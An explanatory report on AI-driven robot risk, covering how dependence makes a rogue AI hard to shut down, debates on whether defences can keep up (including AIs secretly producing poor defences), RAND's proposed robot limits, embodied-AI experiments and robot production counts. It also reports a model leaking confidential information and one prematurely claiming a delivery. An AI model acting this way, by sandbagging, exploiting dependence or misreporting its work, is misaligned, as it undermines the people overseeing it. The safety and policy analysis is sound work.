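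The robotic society might detect an attack first and would have the most advanced defences, but it would have trouble using them. If the robots that repair the grid run on the same software as the robots under suspicion, switching off every robot that runs it would also stop grid repairs. Robots that carry their own computers could keep working after people cut the network, so the authorities might have to find each one.

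This society could still pass if it prepared. Suppose it stores enough food for 30 normal days and would need 90 days to get farms and lorries working by hand. Half rations would make the food last 60 days, which is not enough. If reserve crews could also produce and deliver a third of the normal amount from the start, the store would only have to supply the remaining sixth and would last 180 days. A fairly small reserve could therefore determine whether people dare to use the off switch.

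It would also help if the robots did not all depend on the same few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses access through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault at one of them could affect many businesses at once. Chin and colleagues suggest copying the rules for the world's most important banks, which must hold more capital if their failure would do more damage. An AI company whose failure would stop a country's deliveries could face stricter duties than one that made a photo editor.

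### Why an off switch becomes harder to use

The competition that drives gradual disempowerment also makes societies less able to do without AI. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, business becomes so fast and complicated that people need still more AI to keep up. AI systems first handle emails and office work, then run departments and supply chains that no person could manage.

Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without doing enormous harm. People could still switch the AI off, but doing so would cut off their livelihoods, so the AI doesn't have to resist shutdown.

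Dependence on an AI makes poor detection a worse problem, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose leaving a rogue AI running would do 100 units of harm. If switching it off would do 1 unit, a government should act once it is more than 1 per cent sure the AI is rogue. If dependence raises the harm from switching it off to 30 units, the government should wait until it is more than 30 per cent sure. The AI can then arouse 30 times as much suspicion before anyone has a good reason to stop it, even if it is no better at hiding.

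There is some evidence for the loss of skills. Chin and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists who continuously used AI detected fewer adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. But they also describe the payments firm Klarna, which used AI for two-thirds of its customer service chats and let its workforce shrink, then admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again.

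Klarna shows that dependence on AI can be reversed, but its managers changed course because they had relied on AI too much. Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about AI that works well, since nobody would have a commercial reason to replace it. Klarna could also hire from a large pool of people who knew how to answer customers. A country that had not trained a lorry driver in 20 years would find it much harder to return to human drivers.

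A more general reply is that people can rely on something without losing authority over it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They count a loss of influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, people could still be in charge of an almost fully automated society.

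That is right in principle, but the alternatives cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. A delivery company that kept spare drivers would have higher costs than competitors that didn't, which would put it at a disadvantage. An industry-wide rule therefore seems more promising than voluntary restraint. Competition between countries is harder to deal with, especially for armed forces, because no government can impose a rule on its rivals.

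Chin and colleagues propose that organisations give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, much as they promote staff, and demote it when it does worse than whatever it replaced. They also propose that organisations keep a fallback plan for any work they hand over. A written plan is weak evidence that people can still do the work. A hospital could test whether its staff can by running without its AI for one day a year, though that day would be difficult.

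### Whether defence can keep up

Reserves help people survive a shutdown, but some people hope to make attacks fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is roughly that technology will eventually make it possible to devastate civilisation unless people change how the world is governed. One proposed remedy is a dominant power that watches everyone to stop threats early.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues against that remedy. He says that no single power can watch everybody in a world with several great powers, and that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. He calls his approach *d/acc*, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential technology.

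Buterin's 2025 essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain builds AIs that seem loyal but eventually wipe out humanity with a bioweapon. Buterin points out that the scenario's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, so the second-strongest AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by then. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo (2025) defends the scenario in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which quotes much of what it answers.

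Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better when it is possible, but says it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be trustworthy, while weaker ones may not matter as much. He also expects companies to merge or fall behind, leaving no trustworthy rival to build the defences, and thinks a defending AI six months behind the leader would probably lose.

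Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimate of industrial growth, is less worried about a six-month gap, because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. How far that helps depends on the attack. An AI that needed a robot army would face the same construction delays as the defenders, so the gap might hardly matter. But a pathogen can spread without new factories, and the air filters would have to be in place before its release.

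In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski argues that if the best AIs are working together against people, and people ask them to design the defences, the AIs can produce poor ones or leave out the ones that matter. Davidson suggests that OpenBrain's staff could check for this by asking both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defences, and treating it as suspicious if the AI missed a good idea that the experts had found. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, because people would disagree about whether the omission was sinister or just a different judgement. The check would also catch only omissions of defences that human experts could think of.

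Demski's objection has less force against defences that people build before AI is powerful. People can design air filters, food stores and valves that open only by hand without help from a superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepts that people will have more opportunity to build such defences if advanced AI takes longer to arrive than in his scenario. He also concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he described, which gives partial defences some value.

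Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people seldom build defences in advance, even when they could. He asks why nobody had already made an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some develop after long conversations with chatbots. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments did not end laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous. His examples suggest that defences fall behind because people lack motivation as well as technology, and faster invention would not make them more motivated.

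Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in the areas that matter most. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a new virus, and many old viruses still have no cure. Power and water companies can leave software unrepaired for years or decades, because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. But they note that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. So the attacker's advantage depends partly on how people design and maintain equipment, and robot makers can still make those choices before they build most of their robots.

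### RAND's proposed limits on robots

Vermeer and colleagues argue for acting early. Engineers had to add network connections to much older industrial equipment that was never designed for them, but the robot industry is young enough to build in security from the start. Their framework has three layers, with safe design at the bottom, protection against tampering and hacking in the middle, and laws, liability and bans at the top.

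Their main design rule is *least functionality*, taken from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and anyone who wants to add an ability should have to justify it. A machine that never handles objects should not have hands, and one that only cleans floors should not have a processor that could run a large AI model. This rule favours specialised robots over humanoids.

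They also suggest more specific measures, some of which would conflict with one another or need exceptions:

- **Speed, movement and strength.** Household and gardening robots would move slowly enough not to hurt anyone they bumped into. Robots that lift elderly people would have a limited grip.
- **Updates.** Updating robots only at wired charging stations would keep up regular repairs, prevent faulty updates in the middle of a job and make hijacking harder.
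- **Radio links.** Robots would ignore wireless signals except from authorised sources, but people would keep an encrypted channel for taking control.
- **Safe shutdown.** A failing robot would first avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. This matters most for drones, which can't simply stop where they are.
- **Warnings.** Transmitters at places such as oil refineries would tell robots to stay away, and each robot would broadcast its position and condition to people and machines nearby.
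- **Controllers.** Robots would run on narrow AI for navigation and their particular tasks. A general AI could not write or download a robot's controller unless a person authorised and supervised it.

The last of these would be the hardest to reconcile with current research. Robot foundation models are attractive because they are versatile, and there is no clear point at which one becomes a general AI, so a rule might be strict enough to ban the most useful robots or too loose to ban any.

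Vermeer and colleagues would base some bans on where a robot works. A robot vacuum could be legal in homes and offices, need extra approval on a military base, and be illegal in a command centre or the Oval Office. They would forbid civilians from owning weaponised robots with general AI anywhere. They would consider banning large drones that could do great damage by crashing, and systems that make and deliver hazardous materials without human involvement. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and onboard general AI. Because such robots would also be valuable, they suggest banning them only in some sensitive places and regulating them carefully elsewhere.

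Most of these measures help with the first three tests. Position broadcasts make robots easier to detect, controls on updates and radio help to isolate them, and shutdown modes help to stop them. The measures do little to help people manage without robots, although Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained repair workers might be scarce after an attack. The measures also protect robots mainly from outsiders. If a maker relied on a misaligned AI to write its official updates, and the people who approved them missed the problem, a secure charging station would still install the updates.

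A few of the ideas resemble existing law. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and location in flight. Vermeer and colleagues cite that agency, and the bodies that investigate transport accidents and regulate banks, as examples of the permanent institutions that robots will need.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a country could adopt few restrictions on robots, if any, without some economic loss, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They add that American limits could help Chinese companies, which already include many of the leading humanoid makers, and they regard dependence on Chinese robots as a security risk in itself. A ban would also need agreement that the danger justified it, which they say may be difficult to get before anything has gone wrong.

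Enforcement is another concern. Criminals could build illegal robots, and honest companies could obey the wording of a rule while defeating its aim. There may also be too many robots to inspect. Random checks would help with common violations but would be likely to miss rare ones. If 1 per cent of robots broke a rule, inspectors who examined 299 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, even in a fleet of millions. But if only ten robots in a million had illegal changes, the same inspection would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding any of them.

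## Experiments on what AI can do with a robot body

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how close machines have come to the mix of mobility, skilful hands and general AI that most worries RAND's researchers. In many of the experiments, a language model plans what to do while a separate controller runs the motors. The robot may fail because of a bad plan, clumsy movement, or small errors that build up over a long job.

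### How a robot foundation model works

Most robot foundation models are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Developers start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can recognise a fridge door but hasn't been trained to open one. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

One recent example is π0.7, a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*). The part that interprets these has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A smaller part, the "action expert", then produces an *action chunk*, a short sequence of commands for the joints or the gripper. The robot often carries out only the beginning of a chunk before the model produces another from new images, so it can correct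 a movement that is going wrong.

During training, developers adjust the parameters θ to maximise

E[log p(a | o, C; θ)].

Here a is a recorded chunk of movements, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the instruction and any other context. p is the probability the model gives the recorded movements, and E is the average over all the recordings. π0.7's training uses an approximation of this formula.

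A model trained this way imitates whatever is in its recordings, including mistakes. It may also blend incompatible methods. If half the demonstrators move a cup past a vase on the left and half on the right, a model that averages the two paths would hit the vase. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The developers can then train on failed attempts as well as good ones, and ask the finished model for fast, high-quality work.

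For a long job such as cleaning a kitchen, a separate planning model breaks the work into steps such as "open the fridge door". A person can also take the planner's place and coach the robot aloud. π0.7 has a third model that generates a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, because a verbal instruction may not specify how to grasp the handle.

Many of the recordings come from people teleoperating robots through a task. Others come from robots' own attempts and from first-person videos that people film while they work. Robot recordings are expensive because a real arm has to move for every hour recorded, but companies are collecting a lot of them. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, or about 17 years of 16-hour days.

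### Planning

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, wanted to measure planning alone, so in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) it put six language models in charge of a wheeled robot simple enough to need no VLA. The models could tell it to drive, turn, take a photo, go to a point on a map or send a message. Their job was to deliver butter to someone in an office.

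Each model attempted five parts of the job and then the whole delivery, with five runs of each. Three people did the same tasks remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table compares these people with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specially for robots.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | People |
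|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

None of the six models ever detected that the recipient had moved. In one run, Grok 4 sent a message saying the butter had arrived and started docking the robot six seconds later, before anyone could take it. The researchers found that the pressure of a failing battery could lead a model to share confidential information.

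Sharrock and colleagues conclude that special training for robots did not improve planning. Their evidence is 8 successes in 30 runs against 12 in 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the models and the people is much too large to be chance. But the models are all from 2025, and Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, according to the references in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026).

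Newer models have done better on a different Andon Labs test, which Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes. The test involves flying a drone through an office to find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs divided this into five tasks: building a three-dimensional model of the office from video, working out where the drone is, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. Its staff used AI coding tools to help write a program for each task, and these programs were the standard for judging the models.

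Of the 15 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. In the best of ten simulated runs, it matched or beat the standard on four of the five tasks, but on average it did so on only three. The exception was the three-dimensional model of the office, where the best score was about 47 per cent of the standard. With a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than Andon's program did, but it could not get from room to room and flew the drone into a wall that it had identified as a doorway.

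An AI that takes over an unfamiliar machine also has to work out how to connect to it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with eight employees who had little experience with robots. Two teams of four, one with Claude's help and one without, tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

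The teams did the tasks in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 could not do them alone. In the follow-up, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a subset of the tasks in three trials. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to do four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361 minutes.

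This is a large improvement, but the comparison is with one team of each kind, and a trained roboticist would probably have been faster than either. The tasks were also mostly programming, such as reading data from a camera and a laser scanner, so the result is better evidence of how quickly an AI could take over machines than of what it could physically do with them. Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It positioned the dog behind the ball but then knocked the ball about with too little control to bring it back.

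### Movement

A model can make a sensible plan but lack the control to carry it out. In Butter-Bench, one model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, but drove it off the edge.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how well twelve language models could control different bodies, mostly in simulation. Depending on the test, the models commanded the motors directly, wrote a program to do it, trained their own controller, or gave directions to one that somebody else had already trained.

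Direct control of a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation between commands, so their results show what the models might do if they were much faster. Even with the pauses, no model got a Unitree G1 humanoid up from the floor. The best ones could write programs that kept a four-legged Unitree Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds.

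The models did much better when a trained controller handled the Go2's legs and they only chose its speed and direction. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks, such as walking through a maze or returning to the start from memory. Berman and colleagues give no human score for comparison. A compass reading helped every model they tried it with, which suggests that much of the difficulty was keeping track of where the robot was.

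The models had similar trouble with a real Go2. None could get it round one loop of the office corridors, because they missed turnings or lost track of which corridor they were in. In one run, the robot caught a leg in a rubbish bin and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. In another, Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards a table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

The language models mostly failed at deciding where the robot should go next. Walking was not the main obstacle, since the robot dogs in Project Fetch could already do backflips using routines the manufacturer had programmed.

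### Dexterity and the sense of touch

Handling objects directly was harder for the language models than steering a robot that could already walk. Berman and colleagues had them control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model made 200 attempts. Several models never succeeded, and the best succeeded 11 times (5.5 per cent).

The models did far better when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed movements and they could accept, change or replace each one. But every model paired with MolmoAct did worse on the standard tasks than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overrode good movements so often that it did worse than some older models. Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete, although only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of those. This suggests that supervision helps most when a task goes beyond the VLA's training.

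Physical Intelligence has made VLAs more versatile. In December 2025 it reported that its model had solved very difficult handling tasks, which it called the Robot Olympics, after extra training for them. Its later model needs less task-specific training. *π0.7* (2026) reports that this one general model made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes at least as well as models the company had trained specially for each job.

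π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had never recorded those arms folding laundry. It succeeded as often as expert teleoperators who were using the arms for this task for the first time. The experts had an average of 375 hours of practice at teleoperation, including folding shirts with a smaller robot. Because the people and the model used the same crude grippers, the comparison bears directly on whether robots are held back by their brains or their bodies. For this task, the software got as much out of the hardware as a skilled person could at first. People would presumably improve with practice, however, and the company tested its own model.

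Robots still have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. When someone told a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the job, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers then trained a planner on that coaching, which significantly improved the robot's performance when no one was coaching it.

Methods like these may still face Rodney Brooks's objection, raised in the debate between Cotra and Lee, that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable archive of touch. A video of someone opening a jar shows how the hand moves but not how hard it squeezes, so more video won't be enough if robots need that information.

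The reply is that other sensors, such as infrared alongside a pressure sensor, could fill the gap. Better control might also help, because a robot that checks its cameras often enough can tighten its grip when it sees something slip.

The experiments support the reply for some kinds of work. The version of π0.7 that Ai and colleagues describe receives images and joint positions but no touch readings, yet it can fold clothes and peel vegetables. Touch data also doesn't guarantee success, since the models that controlled the simulated arm received readings from force sensors in the gripper and nearly always failed. On ten of the tasks, a cursor that identified objects and measured their distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. For that model, poor information about where things were seems to have been a bigger problem than a poor sense of touch.

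The beach ball task provides similar evidence. People using a hand-held controller couldn't feel the ball, but they could nudge it to where it needed to go by seeing when it went off course and adjusting the robot dog's next movement. Opus 4.7 had trouble with this kind of correction, which depends more on control than on touch.

Brooks's argument is stronger for work that is hidden from view, such as pushing a connector into place behind a panel. Repairs involve a lot of this work, and machines would have to do repairs to reach the self-sufficiency threshold. Companies can solve a shortage of recordings by paying people to make more. A thousand teleoperators could record 100,000 hours of movement in 13 eight-hour days. But if the robots have no sense of touch, the recordings will contain no touch data.

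### Endurance and compounding errors

Endurance is harder to measure than the other abilities, and seems to be further behind. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence, a leading company in the field, announced as an advance a memory system that lets its models do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. This is still far short of a human's eight-hour shift. A robot may be able to repeat a short task for much longer than ten minutes, because each repetition starts afresh.

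Long jobs are difficult partly because errors compound. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the robot succeeds at each one 99 per cent of the time, and any failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37,

or 37 per cent. To finish 95 per cent of such jobs, the robot would have to succeed at about 99.95 per cent of the steps.

If the robot noticed and corrected nine errors out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps would end in failure, and it would finish the job 90 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. But a robot that mistakes a wall for a doorway may well make the same mistake when it tries again, so recovery may be harder than the calculation suggests.

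The drone test shows how errors in one step can affect later ones. Fable 5 failed to fly the drone between rooms, which Anthropic traced to mistakes in Fable 5's three-dimensional model of the office. Those mistakes affected its estimates of the drone's position and its choice of route.

Models seem to learn little from what happened earlier in a job. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of the record of earlier movements while models were working with the simulated arm, only one model did significantly worse, and some improved. In another test, the models planned a whole route from a map before the robot moved. Practice runs helped on a short course, but on a longer one, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even once after 20 practice runs.

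If each step takes six seconds, a 100-step job takes ten minutes and an eight-hour shift has 4,800 steps. Even the robot that corrects nine errors in ten would complete fewer than 1 in 100 shifts without stopping. Over 24 hours, it would stop about 14 times.

A million such robots would stop about 14 million times a day. If each stoppage took a person ten minutes to fix, the fleet would need roughly 300,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If robots could fix the stoppages equally fast, the work would take up only a tenth of the fleet's time. So a fairly high error rate might not prevent self-sufficiency, as long as the machines could get one another working again.

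An attack can work with even less reliable machines. If each of 20 machines had an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding, and the attack needed only one to succeed, it would work 88 per cent of the time. Robots could therefore be reliable enough to reach the damage threshold long before anyone would trust them to run a factory alone.

### Months of work without people

Laboratory trials are usually too short to reveal rare failures. If a robot completes 200 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At 100 jobs a day, that could mean one or two failures daily. To show with the same confidence that a robot succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. They would also need to vary the conditions, because a robot that works reliably in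 one kitchen may fail often in another.

Simulations make it easier to run more trials, but a simulated motor doesn't wear out unless someone programs it to. A robot that works unattended for months has to keep working despite worn joints, dirty cameras and failing batteries, which can also make its software less accurate. *Physical AI* emphasizes reliability, long-term deployment and how hard it is to transfer skills from simulation to real machines.

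In most physical experiments, people also stand by to keep small mistakes from becoming serious. During the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off before it hit anything. An unattended robot would have needed to detect the danger itself, or another machine would have had to deal with the result. No robot in these experiments was asked to repair itself or another robot in the field.

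This is one reason a successful demonstration may be a poor guide to useful work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer says the results made him more optimistic but warns that much work remains after a demonstration. He also says that a humanoid falls over if it loses power, and that it has to move a leg very fast to catch itself, which makes it dangerous to be near. He thinks a wheeled base with arms would be a quicker way to make a safe robot.

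The experiments also used one robot at a time for each task, so they show little about how a fleet would behave. Robots running the same model could share what they learned, and one that got stuck could call another for help. But they might also get stuck for the same reason. If 1,000 robots each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, about ten would fail, leaving about 990 to help them, whereas a faulty update installed on all of them might disable all 1,000 at once.

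## Counts of machines that can move and act on their own

Manufacturers worldwide made about 50 million robots in 2025, roughly two-thirds of them small wheeled machines, mostly robot vacuums. That total is the sum of estimates for five kinds of machine in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière also estimated how long yearly output took to double between 2022 and 2025.

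Output differs from the number of machines in use, because vacuums wear out and some military drones explode on their first flight. The last column of the table gives approximate numbers in use at the end of 2025. The figure for robot arms is an industry count. The other four are rough estimates that assume every machine lasts three years and output grew at the rate shown.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output | In use |
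|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 21,000 |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 5 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 80 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 40 million |

The count of robot arms comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59 per cent. IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth but far slower than for newer kinds of robot.

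IFR also surveys service robots, which work outside factory production. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of about 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025 and almost 250,000 professional ones. Nearly half of the professional robots move goods, for example in warehouses. These totals come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so they are a poor measure of growth.

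Quadrupeds are the best evidence that walking robots can sell in large numbers for practical work, since customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent, and that the cheapest models cost about $1,600. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more than the one for humanoids, which started from only a few hundred machines a year.

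### Humanoids in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids there are. For 2025, Epoch estimates 16,000, while the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). IFR counted 7,000, but included only models taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial and professional work.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 are further apart. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a little over 22,000 worldwide. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that figure alongside a count of 19,100 from another research firm and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

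Counterpoint's figures are the most useful for following growth because they cover several periods. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids between July and September 2026, and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The three-month figure matches shipments for the whole of 2025. In August, Counterpoint had forecast that 2026 shipments would pass 50,000, or 3.1 times the 2025 figure. At that rate, shipments would double about every seven months, slightly slower than Epoch's figure of six months.

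A few companies make most of these robots. Chinese makers shipped more than 97 per cent of the humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The five largest suppliers had 86 per cent of the market in that period, according to Counterpoint, up from the 73 per cent that Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported for 2025. AgiBot's share fell from 43 per cent in the first half to 29 per cent in the third quarter as UBTECH, another Chinese company, grew, but the five largest suppliers still had 85 per cent.

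AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is a rough upper limit on how many humanoids anyone could reach through a single maker today. The real number is probably lower, because some of the 20,000 will have broken or stayed in the warehouse, and AgiBot's three product lines may not share every flaw.

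### Driverless vehicles and drones

There are far fewer driverless taxis than humanoids, but the taxis are much heavier, faster and better at their job. Waymo, the American market leader, had about 4,000 in October 2026. The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To get from 4,000 to 20,000 in 14 months, the fleet would have to double every six months.

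In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 driverless taxis at the end of September, and WeRide had a fleet of more than 1,800 at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz* reports that Pony.ai is aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. Baidu's Apollo Go service covered 30 cities by October, but Huxiu gives no fleet size for it.

Tesla is catching up in Texas, where companies must register the vehicles they are allowed to run without a driver. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), from a site for Tesla enthusiasts, found 1,297 Waymos and 1,302 Teslas on the register on 11 November, up from 739 Teslas a month earlier. A registered car isn't necessarily in service and may carry a safety attendant. More than half of the Teslas were Model Ys, which the company has mass-produced for years. If its software were good enough, its driverless fleet could therefore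 grow much faster than one that depended on a new factory.

Together these four companies have roughly 10,000 vehicles. The sum mixes different dates and definitions, and leaves out Baidu and the smaller operators.

Epoch's five categories also leave out driverless mining trucks, which can matter even in small numbers. Five loaded Caterpillar 797Fs would outweigh all 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, even if each humanoid weighed 75 kilograms.

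Denain and Rivière cite output of more than 2 million first-person-view military drones a year, which grew out of small workshops after Russia invaded Ukraine. Each drone normally needs its own pilot, who steers it by watching video from its camera, so the number of pilots limits how many can fly at once. Many of these drones carry explosives and destroy themselves on their target, so 2 million made in a year may leave only a small stock.

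### How fast output could grow

If the trends of 2022 to 2025 continued, there would be about 75 million humanoid robots in the world by 2031. Denain and Rivière call this projection very speculative. They are more interested in what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that demand was almost unlimited and money no longer limited production.

They first look at how quickly production grew in earlier emergencies. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after demand jumped. The last column divides the factor after the jump by the factor before it.

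| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

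Denain and Rivière take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times from the cases they consider most comparable. Output of quadruped robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year. The low end of the speed-up would raise that to 3.2-fold, doubling output every seven months, and the high end would raise it to fivefold, doubling output every five months. They round this to between five and eight months. Output of drones, wheeled robots and arms would double every 10 to 16 months.

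The range leaves out rubber, whose production sped up far more, and the drones, whose production sped up less. Leaving out the drones matters because they are the only robots in the table. If drone production in general sped up only as much as theirs did, it would double about every 20 months. But a robot that could replace a worker would be worth far more to its buyers than anything in the table, and that might draw in more money than any of these wars did.

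Denain and Rivière expect a determined company to need six to nine months to build a new factory in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant could take as little as six months. Until the new factories opened, output could not rise much above its current trend.

To estimate how many factories would be needed, they start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will produce 60 per cent of that, which is close to the number of vehicles a car factory makes in the same space. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

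However, RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year. Even at 500 a year, the same output would require more than 12 times as much space. The comparison with car factories makes the lower space estimate believable, but nobody has yet built nearly that many humanoids per unit of space.

Building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. That is a small workforce for 10 million robots a year, but these workers could still stop production by walking out, as could the workers who made the parts.

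Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful. Manufacturers make some 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. The exception is the precision *reducer*, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force (torque). A reducer trades speed for torque, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 reducers.

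The simple humanoid in Epoch's calculation needs six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in places such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the limit is

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

This limit is about 30 times 2025 output, but only eight times the rate at which makers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. It holds only if nobody else buys reducers. If other customers kept half the supply, the limit would fall to 250,000.

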